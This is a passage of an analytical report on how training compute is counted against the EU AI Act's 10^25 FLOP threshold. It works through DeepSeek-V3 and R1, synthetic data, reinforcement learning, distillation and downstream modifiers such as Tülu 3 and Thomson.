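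Using 8-bit operations could save DeepSeek chip time and memory, but it didn't reduce the operation count, so it had no legal benefit. Counting each 8-bit operation as half would have put DeepSeek-V3 further below the line, at somewhere above 1.6×10^24 FLOP, without changing its classification.

A training run that mixes number formats of different precision has no single peak speed, which can complicate the hardware calculation. When the formats run on the same chip at the same time, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format and accepting that the result may be too high. For DeepSeek-V3, this means using the 8-bit peak, which is safe with a measured utilisation but badly misleading if utilisation is assumed to be 50%.

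The study is less consistent about more extreme formats. It suggests that the six in the usual formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental design that stores weights in a single bit and replaces multiplications with additions. But it gets that number by comparing the energy each operation uses, and the Commission's rule counts every operation equally, regardless of energy. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't raise this problem, since its 8-bit operations are ordinary floating-point multiplications and additions.

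### What the doubts about DeepSeek would change

DeepSeek-V3 performed far better than people expected from a model trained with so little compute, and some of them concluded that DeepSeek had understated its resources. Their doubts concern the company's costs, chips and research, and only some of these doubts relate to the operation count.

The best-known figure, the training cost of 5.6 million dollars, does not affect the compute estimate, because price is not an input to either formula. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour. At four dollars an hour, the run would have cost 11.2 million dollars and used the same number of operations. Patel and colleagues, who may well be right, rejected the popular reading of the figure as the cost of the model, because it leaves out research, staff and the cost of owning the hardware.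 They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about 1.6 billion dollars and that running them cost another 944 million.

Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. This is compatible with a training run on 2,048 chips, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, kept them in several places, and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. Zhao and colleagues say that the network they built for DeepSeek-V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over two thousand.

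A large stock of chips does show that DeepSeek could have crossed the line. At the speed measured for DeepSeek-V3, 20,000 H800s and H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 15 days, if DeepSeek could have used them all in one run. This makes a false disclosure possible, but it isn't evidence of one. The model's compute count would change only if the training run had been larger than DeepSeek said.

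At the measured speed, DeepSeek-V3's training run would have needed 7.2 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, about 2.6 times the disclosed number. That would have kept the 2,048 chips busy for 147 days instead of 57. DeepSeek can't have hidden the extra computation by understating the number of active parameters, because anyone can inspect those. It would have had to train the model on about 40 trillion tokens, and the downloadable model doesn't reveal how many were used. Such a run is conceivable, since the Commission's annex includes small models trained on 36 trillion tokens, but 40 trillion is nearly three times what DeepSeek reported.

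Epoch AI examined the disclosure and found no evidence of under-reporting. It estimated pre-training at 3×10^24 FLOP and considered 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this size. It thought the reported GPU-hours were, if anything, high for such a design, whereas a company hiding compute would more likely report too few. Epoch AI's estimate is not fully independent, because it uses DeepSeek's own token count. Nobody outside the company has published the training logs that would confirm that count, though the Commission could ask for them.

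DeepSeek says its figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours excludes research runs. According to Zhao and colleagues, the company tested each new technique on small models, did limited tuning at large scale, and then did a single full run. The European Commission doesn't require providers to count experiments that help a model only through what people learn from them. Erben and colleagues would also exclude such experiments, arguing that they advance the field more than any one model.

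Excluding research compute could matter more to DeepSeek-V3's classification than anything in the dispute over chips. Epoch AI found in its budget study that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending at the companies it examined, which include OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's research for the model took a little more than twice as much compute as the final run, a rule that counted research would put DeepSeek-V3 over the line. DeepSeek hasn't published a figure for its research compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it would.

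The exclusion doesn't apply if a developer builds parameters from an earlier run into the finished model. The compute used to produce them then counts, even if that run began as an experiment. Nothing in DeepSeek's account of one full training run suggests that this happened.

The Commission's rules could still add some compute to the total for post-training, where DeepSeek used answers written by an early version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. For the total to reach the line, generating those answers and any other uncounted work would have to have used about 6×10^24 FLOP, more than all of pre-training.

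## Whether synthetic data, reinforcement learning and distillation count

The 3.3×10^24 FLOP figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only pre-training. Developers now also use compute for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Whether that compute counts toward the total depends on the meaning of "cumulative" in Article 51(2), which the article doesn't define.

### Three versions of "cumulative"

Recital 111, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, comes closest to a legal definition of what counts as training computation. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals can't override them. As the European Commission quotes it, the cumulative amount of computation includes what is used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training on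 a smaller, chosen set of data. This test of purpose has no obvious limit, because developers also run experiments and train helper models to improve the final model.

The annex to the Commission's Guidelines starts with an almost equally broad rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission then lists exceptions, and warns that the list may change as the technology does.

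Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test in their study for the Joint Research Centre. They would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Their example of the second case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations, and training on that move took only 10^11. Counting only the parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the computation. The moves were useful mainly to AlphaGo Zero at that stage of its training, so Erben and colleagues count the computation that produced them.

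| Compute spent on | Guidelines (European Commission) | JRC study (Erben and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Excluded if other models could reuse the data; counts if it depends on the model's current state |
| Generating samples that the provider then discards | Counts | Excluded |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded if reusable |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Excluded, unless teacher and student train together |
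| A teacher's forward passes | Count, unless the output is public | Count if the teacher supplies training signals; excluded if it writes reusable text |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Excluded | Excluded if the reward model is fixed; counts if the two models train together |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Evaluations | Excluded | Excluded |

### Why the lists differ

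The main disagreement is over private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues compare it to human-written text. Because a company can store it, sell it and train several models on it, they treat the compute used to make it as separate from the compute used to train any one model. They also point out that filtering makes the compute per sample unpredictable, since a developer may keep the best of ten answers or the best of a hundred.

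The Commission avoids that problem by counting everything the provider generated. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count all 100, because it couldn't have picked the best 10 without the others. A company that generates its own data can do this by looking up how long its chips ran, without working out the compute for each sample. This approach is also closer to the law, since Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital is in tension with their recommendation.

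The Commission's rule has an awkward result, though, because it excludes failed data-generation experiments whose results the provider discards. A provider that generates a million samples and discards them all may therefore have nothing to add, while one that keeps a thousand has to count the compute used to generate the full million.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. For example, DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a later model, that some of the web pages in DeepSeek-V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Nobody could reliably find all of those answers or work out how much compute was used to generate them. But the exclusion gives a provider near the line a reason to publish its own synthetic data, since the annex doesn't limit the exclusion to data that someone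 else generated.

Neither list includes the compute used earlier to train a teacher model. If that compute counted, a one-billion-parameter model trained on even a few answers from Llama 3.1 405B would be over the line, because Llama's 3.8×10^25 FLOP would be added to its total. The drawback of excluding this compute is that a student model can gain a great deal from it without any of it appearing in the student's own total.

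A teacher's forward passes are harder to classify under the JRC study's test. In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's "soft labels", the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Erben and colleagues count the computation behind these labels as specific to the student. But a fixed teacher gives the same probabilities for the same text whatever the student's state, so a developer could store them for another student that uses the same tokens. The study lists distillation among its unresolved problems. The Commission's rule is simpler here because it excludes only the teacher's training.

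Whether helper models count can matter a lot in reinforcement learning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an answer will score, and this "value model" is usually about as large as the main one. The Commission excludes the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues would probably count that compute, because the two models train together and each depends on the other. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has no value model. It generates several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. Generating all of these answers counts under both sets of rules, because even the bad ones help set the average and so aren't discarded.

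### DeepSeek-R1 under both sets of rules

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek made it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 before post-training, so its training compute count starts at 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues say that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute budget. Their source is an early estimate by Epoch AI, which had to guess several of the inputs. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. That comes to about 2.1 trillion tokens. Epoch AI counted eight operations per active parameter for each token, four to generate it and four for the backward pass:

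(2.1 × 10^12) × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Generation takes four operations per parameter for each token, instead of the usual two, because attention in this model takes about as much computation as the parameters' arithmetic at that text length. The resulting estimate is a little under 20% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty.

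Epoch AI's estimates turned out to be far too high. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that each step had 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, rather than the 65,536 Epoch AI had assumed. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 tokens after that. Even if every answer had reached the cap, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, a tenth of Epoch AI's figure.

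The same paper also gives the GPU-hours, all on H800 chips. DeepSeek used 101,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental first version trained only by reinforcement learning, 5,000 to create data for fine-tuning, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 is about 5% of what DeepSeek-V3 took. At the speed DeepSeek measured when it trained DeepSeek-V3, this gives:

147,000 × 3,600 × (385 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

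The true figure is probably lower, because chips usually run less efficiently in reinforcement learning. In its study of company budgets, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, which gives between 5×10^22 and 2.1×10^23 FLOP at the 8-bit peak. The early estimate of 6.1×10^23 FLOP can't be right for R1-Zero, because the chips would have had to run at 85% of their 8-bit peak for all 101,000 hours.

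| Added to DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Extra compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for R1 and its data, without R1-Zero | 6×10^22 | 3.4×10^24 |
| All published GPU-hours | 2.0×10^23 | 3.5×10^24 |
| Epoch AI's estimate for one round of reinforcement learning | 6.1×10^23 | 3.9×10^24 |
| The same estimate for two rounds | 1.2×10^24 | 4.5×10^24 |

R1 is below half the 10^25 FLOP line in every row, so the error in the 20% figure doesn't change its status. But the error matters when R1 is used as evidence about post-training in general, because R1 was the only leading reasoning model of its time with detailed public figures.

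Under the Guidelines, R1-Zero's training probably doesn't count towards R1's total, although it used more than two-thirds of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 doesn't contain R1-Zero's parameters. R1-Zero served as a teacher, and the compute used to generate its answers for R1 does count. Epoch AI explains that DeepSeek included cleaned-up versions of those answers among the first examples for R1. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* also describes R1's first stage as fine-tuning on R1-Zero's data.

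DeepSeek then did much the same thing again. It put a copy of the base model through a first round of reinforcement learning, had that copy generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy on those and 200,000 others. One more round of reinforcement learning turned the fresh copy into the final R1. Together, the samples contained 4.3 billion tokens, so two or three passes through them took only 2×10^21 to 3×10^21 FLOP.

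A larger developer could use distillation to stay under the line. Suppose it pre-trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and spends 4×10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2×10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If it then uses that model as a teacher and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on a few billion tokens of its answers, the new model's total is barely above 8×10^24. The Commission's exclusion of the teacher's training compute applies even when the teacher is a version of the same model. But the general rule, which counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, suggests the opposite result, so a provider that relied on the exclusion here would be taking a risk.

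The 5,000 GPU-hours DeepSeek used to create data also give some idea of how much compute discarded samples can add. The reasoning samples it kept total about 4.1 billion tokens, which would take 3×10^20 FLOP to generate at two operations per active parameter per token. Even at 5% utilisation, 5,000 GPU-hours provide 1.8×10^21 FLOP, six times as much. Attention explains part of the gap, but discarded answers probably account for much of it, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones.

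### How many generated tokens it takes to reach the line

Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so for DeepSeek-V3 it takes about 2 × 37 billion, or 7.4×10^10, operations. The model is 6.7×10^24 FLOP short of the line, so the number of tokens needed is:

(6.7 × 10^24) ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 9 × 10^13

Synthetic data alone was unlikely to put DeepSeek-V3 over the 10^25 FLOP line. DeepSeek would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times as much text as it used for pre-training. At the speed it measured in pre-training, this would have taken 4.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million to train the original model.

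A model needs fewer tokens to reach the line if it also trains on what it generates. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it, plus two more if a fixed copy of the model processes the token for comparison. At ten operations per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would still need about 18 trillion tokens, more than 80 times the maximum R1-Zero could have generated.

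The result is very different for a model that starts at 9.4×10^24 FLOP. With the same number of active parameters, it reaches the line after generating about 8 trillion tokens, or about 2 trillion if it also trains on them, using Epoch AI's figure of eight operations. Reinforcement learning on the scale that Epoch AI first estimated for R1 would bring it to 1.001×10^25, just over the line. The amount calculated from DeepSeek's GPU-hours would bring it to only 9.6×10^24.

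The choice of rule also matters for this model if the missing 6×10^23 FLOP went into private text that other models could reuse. The Guidelines count that compute, which puts the model at the 10^25 line, while the JRC study's test excludes it, which leaves the model at 9.4×10^24. The Guidelines would also exclude the compute if the provider published the text.

Erben and colleagues suggest another allowance that would have a large effect here. Providers wouldn't have to track operations in detail if those operations together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks. They reason that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so small errors rarely matter. But a model reported at 9.4×10^24 FLOP could then have used 1.17×10^25, which is over the line. The Commission did not adopt this allowance, and its 30% error margin still applies to a provider's best estimate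 of everything that counts.

### Outputs bought from another company's model

Companies often train on answers from a model they don't own. NVIDIA trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra partly on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. When the answers come through a paid service and stay private, the Guidelines appear to require the buyer to count the forward passes that generated them. The annex refers to synthetic data that is not publicly accessible and makes no exception for data generated by another company's model.

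The buyer usually can't do this calculation accurately. It knows how many tokens it received, but not how many active parameters the seller's model has, and the seller may hide the reasoning that came before each answer. Suppose a company with a model at 9.4×10^24 FLOP buys one trillion tokens. If the seller's model has 100 billion active parameters, the tokens add 2×10^23 FLOP and the buyer's model stays below the line. If it has a trillion, they add 2×10^24 and the buyer's model goes over. The seller could work out the number, but the annex makes the buyer, as provider of the new model, responsible for the estimate.

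Erben and colleagues treat this as a reason not to count reusable data at all. Their example is UltraFeedback, a public dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They also argue that the rules shouldn't favour companies that buy synthetic data over those that generate their own. The Guidelines formally treat both alike, but only a company that generates its own data can count the compute accurately. A buyer can still give a range and document its assumptions, as the Commission asks all providers to do. It could also keep its purchases small. In early 2025 OpenAI charged 60 dollars per million output tokens for o1, so a trillion would have cost 60 million dollars at the list price.

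DeepSeek's dispute with OpenAI is the best-known case. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says that it trained V3-Base, R1's base model, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that OpenAI's answers got in because other people had put them on the web. It also says it did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. For R1's later training, DeepSeek says the reasoning samples came from its own models and the rest of the data was largely reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

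If DeepSeek's account is right, the OpenAI text was public and adds nothing to the count. If DeepSeek instead used private outputs, as suspected, it should count the forward passes that generated them, but not the training of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could only estimate that number, while OpenAI could calculate it from its own records if it knew which accounts were involved.

The compute used to generate any OpenAI outputs in R1's training data would be too small to affect R1's classification. Even if all 4.3 billion tokens in R1's main fine-tuning set had come from an OpenAI model with a trillion active parameters, a deliberately extreme assumption, generating them would have taken 8.6×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10^25 line. If nine answers had been discarded for every one kept, the total would still be under 1% of the line. The dispute is about whether DeepSeek copied a competitor's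 abilities, which can hardly be judged from a count of operations.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

In early 2025 most of these questions concerned small amounts of compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that January that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players". Epoch AI estimated that this stage took about 10^23 FLOP for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, less than 1% of the compute used for its base model, and that the share for Phi-4-reasoning was under 0.01%. But the leading companies were scaling up fast. OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this figure covers reasoning training alone. It expected that at this pace, reasoning training could match the total compute of the largest training runs within about a year.

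In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) found that the labs were concentrating on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning and that major capability gains were coming from it. In November 2026, Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, compared the resources needed for frontier post-training with those needed for pre-training in early 2023 (*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

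Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that it spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article takes this as a sign that post-training now uses more compute than pre-training across the frontier labs. One coding model is weak evidence for that, and the largest labs haven't published how they divide compute between the two.

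Research on the best way to split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning doesn't settle the matter either. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that included very small language models, suggesting that reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the total budget grows. In the simplified mathematical model studied in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

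The effect on classification is easy to calculate. If reinforcement learning takes r times as much compute as pre-training, a model reaches the line when its pre-training compute is 10^25 ÷ (1 + r):

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Pre-training compute at which the total reaches the line (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in DeepSeek-R1 by GPU-hours | 9.5×10^24 |
| 20% | 8.3×10^24 |
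| 100% | 5.0×10^24 |
| 200% | 3.3×10^24 |

A reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, in the last row, would cross the 10^25 FLOP line if reinforcement learning took about twice as much compute as pre-training. That is roughly 30 times the compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on R1 and R1-Zero together. Reinforcement learning on this scale would have seemed far-fetched in January 2025, but it no longer does.

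The definition matters less for the largest models, which can cross the line in pre-training alone, as Llama 3.1 405B did. Anthropic's chief science officer said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. That limit is ten times the line, so those models could still be well over the line. The definition most affects developers with a base model between about 3×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and enough chips for a long run of reinforcement learning.

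All of these totals leave out the compute that a model uses after release. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, like its American and British counterparts, applies only to training. The operations a reasoning model uses to generate a thousand tokens therefore count during reinforcement learning but not when it generates the same tokens for a customer, even though the longer reasoning may be what makes the answer good.

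## Models built from another model's weights

Pre-training is usually the most expensive part of building a model, so developers often start from existing weights, either their own or ones another company has published. The AI Act puts its duties on the provider of a model but doesn't specify when a reworked model counts as a new one. The European Commission's Guidelines give one answer for the original provider and another for everyone else.

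### Later versions from the same provider

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model or pays someone else to do. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from one pre-training run, so they count as a single model, although they have different names and behave very differently. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that a model still counts as the same model even when the provider fine-tunes it for a special purpose.

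Providers often make small changes to released models, and some sell a heavily post-trained version under a new name. The European Commission says it is currently hard to define which of these changes are relevant, so it treats every descendant of one training run as the same model, which it says gives providers legal certainty.

The Guidelines don't settle how to count compute when a provider builds two products from one base model. Suppose the provider pre-trains the base with 9.2×10^24 FLOP and trains each product with another 5×10^23. Each product totals 9.7×10^24, below the line, but the base and both products together total 1.02×10^25. If the two products are one model, the combined figure arguably applies. But the Commission asks providers to count compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training one product adds nothing to the other's capabilities.

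### Modifications by another company

The Guidelines call a company that changes someone else's model a "downstream modifier". It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for such a change is again compute:

compute used for the modification > one third of the original model's training compute

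The threshold is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. If the modifier trains all the parameters in the ordinary way, using a third of the original compute means training on a third as many tokens.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold of about 3.3×10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original is a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3×10^22 (a third of 10^23) if it isn't. The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the normal one, which is a third of the original's compute. For DeepSeek-V3, the normal threshold is 1.1×10^24 FLOP, but a modifier who couldn't estimate the model's compute would face the 3.3×10^22 threshold, which is 33 times lower.

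The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A modifier that does become a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the extra duties.

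It can be unclear who counts as the modifier, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Tülu 3 405B

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 405B by post-training Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimated the compute for one step, direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The step used about 150 million tokens. Training took six operations per parameter for each token, and running a reference copy of the model for comparison took two more:

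8 × (150 × 10^6) × (405 × 10^9) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

The threshold is a third of Llama's 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3×10^25, which is roughly 26,000 times the estimate. The estimate leaves out the institute's other post-training, including supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, but adding it is unlikely to bring the total near the threshold. Erben and colleagues roughly guess that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of the 405B model used 3.5×10^23 FLOP, less than 3% of the threshold.

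The institute would have had to train the model on about 5.2 trillion tokens to become a provider under the compute criterion. It would have needed about 7.8 trillion if it had frozen nearly all the parameters, because a frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six.

A company could use 1.2×10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without becoming the model's provider, because that amount is below the threshold for modifying Llama. A new model trained with the same amount of compute would exceed the 10^25 line.

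The Guidelines don't specify who is responsible for smaller modifications. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that a model fine-tuned on new data can have different biases and risks without anyone updating its documentation. Orrick infers from the Guidelines' silence that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. That would be hard on Meta, which can't supervise everyone who downloads Llama. The Commission's reason for moving the duties to those who make large modifications is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk. The effects of a small change may be just as hard to foresee.

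### A modified DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is below the 10^25 FLOP line, so anyone who modifies it has to consider two thresholds. The first determines whether they become a provider, and the second determines whether the modified model is presumed to have systemic risk. Under the Guidelines, the compute used to produce any reused weights counts toward the second threshold, so the modified model's total includes DeepSeek-V3's 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

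| Compute added to DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Modifier's position under the compute criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1×10^24 | Up to 4.4×10^24 | Not a provider |
| 1.1×10^24 to 6.7×10^24 | 4.4×10^24 to 10^25 | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model |
| More than 6.7×10^24 | More than 10^25 | Provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk |

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much a modifier could change a model without reaching the first threshold. DeepSeek's published GPU-hours for R1, including its experimental first version, come to about 2.0×10^23 FLOP. If another company had done this work on DeepSeek-V3's base model, it would have used less than a fifth of the compute that makes a modifier a provider, yet produced one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025, which is surely a significant change in capabilities. The compute criterion is only indicative, so the Commission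 could still treat such a company as the provider, but the company would have had little warning. The Joint Research Centre commissioned a separate study that proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour.

Some modifications now use far more than a third of the base model's training compute. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026), a Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the training came from the base model. Cursor's own share would then be three times the base's compute, or nine times the threshold. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* confirms that the next version has the same base. The newsletter handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share for that version at 85%, which is between five and six times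 the base's compute. Cursor hasn't supported these percentages with an operation count, but they would have to be badly wrong for its share to be less than a third of the base's compute.

Cursor didn't name the base model when it released Composer 2. The Decoder reports that its identity came out only after Kimi employees examined the model. Until then, outsiders estimating the total had no reason to include Moonshot's compute. Leaving it out could matter because, if the 85% figure is right, Composer 2.5 crosses the 10^25 FLOP line as soon as the base's compute exceeds 1.5×10^24 FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters, Kimi K2.5 would reach that after training on about 8 trillion tokens, roughly half as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

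### When nobody has to notify

A model's total compute, including that of reused weights, determines its classification, while the compute a modifier adds determines whether the modifier is a provider. These rules are compatible, but for some base models they leave neither the original provider nor the modifier clearly required to notify the Commission. Suppose a company adds 2×10^24 FLOP to another company's base model of 9×10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1×10^25, which is over the line. The addition is only 22% of the original compute, so the modifier isn't a provider under the compute criterion, and the original provider's own model is still below the line. If the original provider had done the same training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

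A company that adds less than a third to a base model's training compute can still push it past 10^25 FLOP if the base took more than 7.5×10^24. With several modifiers in a row, the base can be smaller. For example, three companies might in turn add 1.5×10^24, 2×10^24 and 2.5×10^24 FLOP to a base of 5×10^24. Each adds less than a third of the total it started from, but the final model is at 1.1×10^25. Whether this chain falls outside the rule depends on what "original model" means. If it means the first base, the second and third additions are 40% and 50%, which would make both companies providers.

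### Thomson

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and news, is a rare example of a modifier that has published its own calculation. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe two models that the company built from Alibaba's open Qwen models. The larger one started from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. They used the hardware formula from the Guidelines, with a peak speed of 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second for NVIDIA's B200 chips:

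| Training of Thomson-1.0-Large | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5×10^23 |
| Preference training, two stages | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5×10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, two stages | 208 and 224 | 8.4 | 35% and 56% | 1.8×10^23 |
| Models that scored the answers | 32 | 8.4 | 35% and 56% | 2.6×10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.6×10^23 |

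The total is probably too high. A utilisation of 85% is well above the 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues consider usual, and Chen and colleagues took their percentages from training the smaller model. If utilisation were 30% throughout, the total would be 2.1×10^23 FLOP.

Chen and colleagues compare 4.6×10^23 with the 10^25 line and conclude that the model is not in the upper class. This leaves out the compute that Alibaba spent on the Qwen base, which the Guidelines include because Thomson reuses its weights. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of tokens behind the base, but 36 trillion, the highest figure among the Commission's own example models, would mean:

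6 × (17 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Including the base model's training compute would raise Thomson's total about ninefold, to 4.1×10^24 FLOP, still well below the EU's line. Alibaba would have had to train the base model on about 94 trillion tokens for the total to exceed 10^25, so the conclusion is very likely right even though the calculation is incomplete.

The base model's compute matters more for whether Thomson Reuters is a provider. If the base took 3.7×10^24 FLOP, the company added about an eighth of that, which is below the one-third threshold. If Alibaba trained the base on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens, the same addition is above the threshold. If Thomson Reuters can't estimate the base's compute, a fallback threshold of 3.3×10^22 FLOP applies, and the company's addition is 14 times that. As a provider, the company would have the ordinary duties for its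 changes, but not those for systemic risk.

In its developers' own tests, Thomson's average score was 78.5, up from 73.0 for its base model and one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The largest gains were in political neutrality, from 51.5% to 97.3%, and in tests with long texts, from 53.0% to 75.3%. The average rose by about five points for legal work and three for tax work, both of which the company trained for, while the coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%.

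An intermediate version of the model is stronger evidence that a small modification can matter. Before the main training, the developers adjusted the base model's values using 5.1×10^20 FLOP, about as much as the preference step in Tülu 3 405B. The resulting model, Snowdon-1.0-Large, scored 85.3% on political neutrality, compared with 51.5% for the base model. But its score in adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9% to 78.8%, before later training raised it to 93.4%. A modifier that had released the intermediate version would have noticeably changed the model's safety with less than a thousandth of the compute threshold set by the one-third rule.

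### Distilled and compressed models

A model distilled from a larger one could count as either a new model or a version of an existing one.

The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 turn out to be fairly easy to place. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The largest started from Llama 3.3 70B, at about 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set would have added:

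6 × (70 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) × 3 ≈ 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP

The distilled model is a modified Llama, not a version of R1, because its weights come from Meta's pre-training run. The compute DeepSeek added is about 0.3% of the amount that would make DeepSeek the provider. The Guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. Including R1's total of about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which counts all of its published GPU-hours, would bring the distilled model to 9.8×10^24, just short of the line. With the higher hardware count for DeepSeek-V3, it would be over.

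The rules conflict when a provider distils its own model into a new one. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3×10^25 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small student from scratch with 10^24 FLOP. The compute count leaves out the teacher's training, so it makes the student an ordinary model. But the European Commission says techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends, and gives this as a reason for defining "model" broadly. If the student is part of the teacher's lifecycle, it has the teacher's status and all the extra duties.

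The better reading is probably that a student model takes on its teacher's status only if it is built from the teacher's weights. A student trained from scratch has its own pre-training run, and the exclusion would achieve little for a provider's own students if they took on the teacher's status anyway. The Commission hasn't confirmed this reading.

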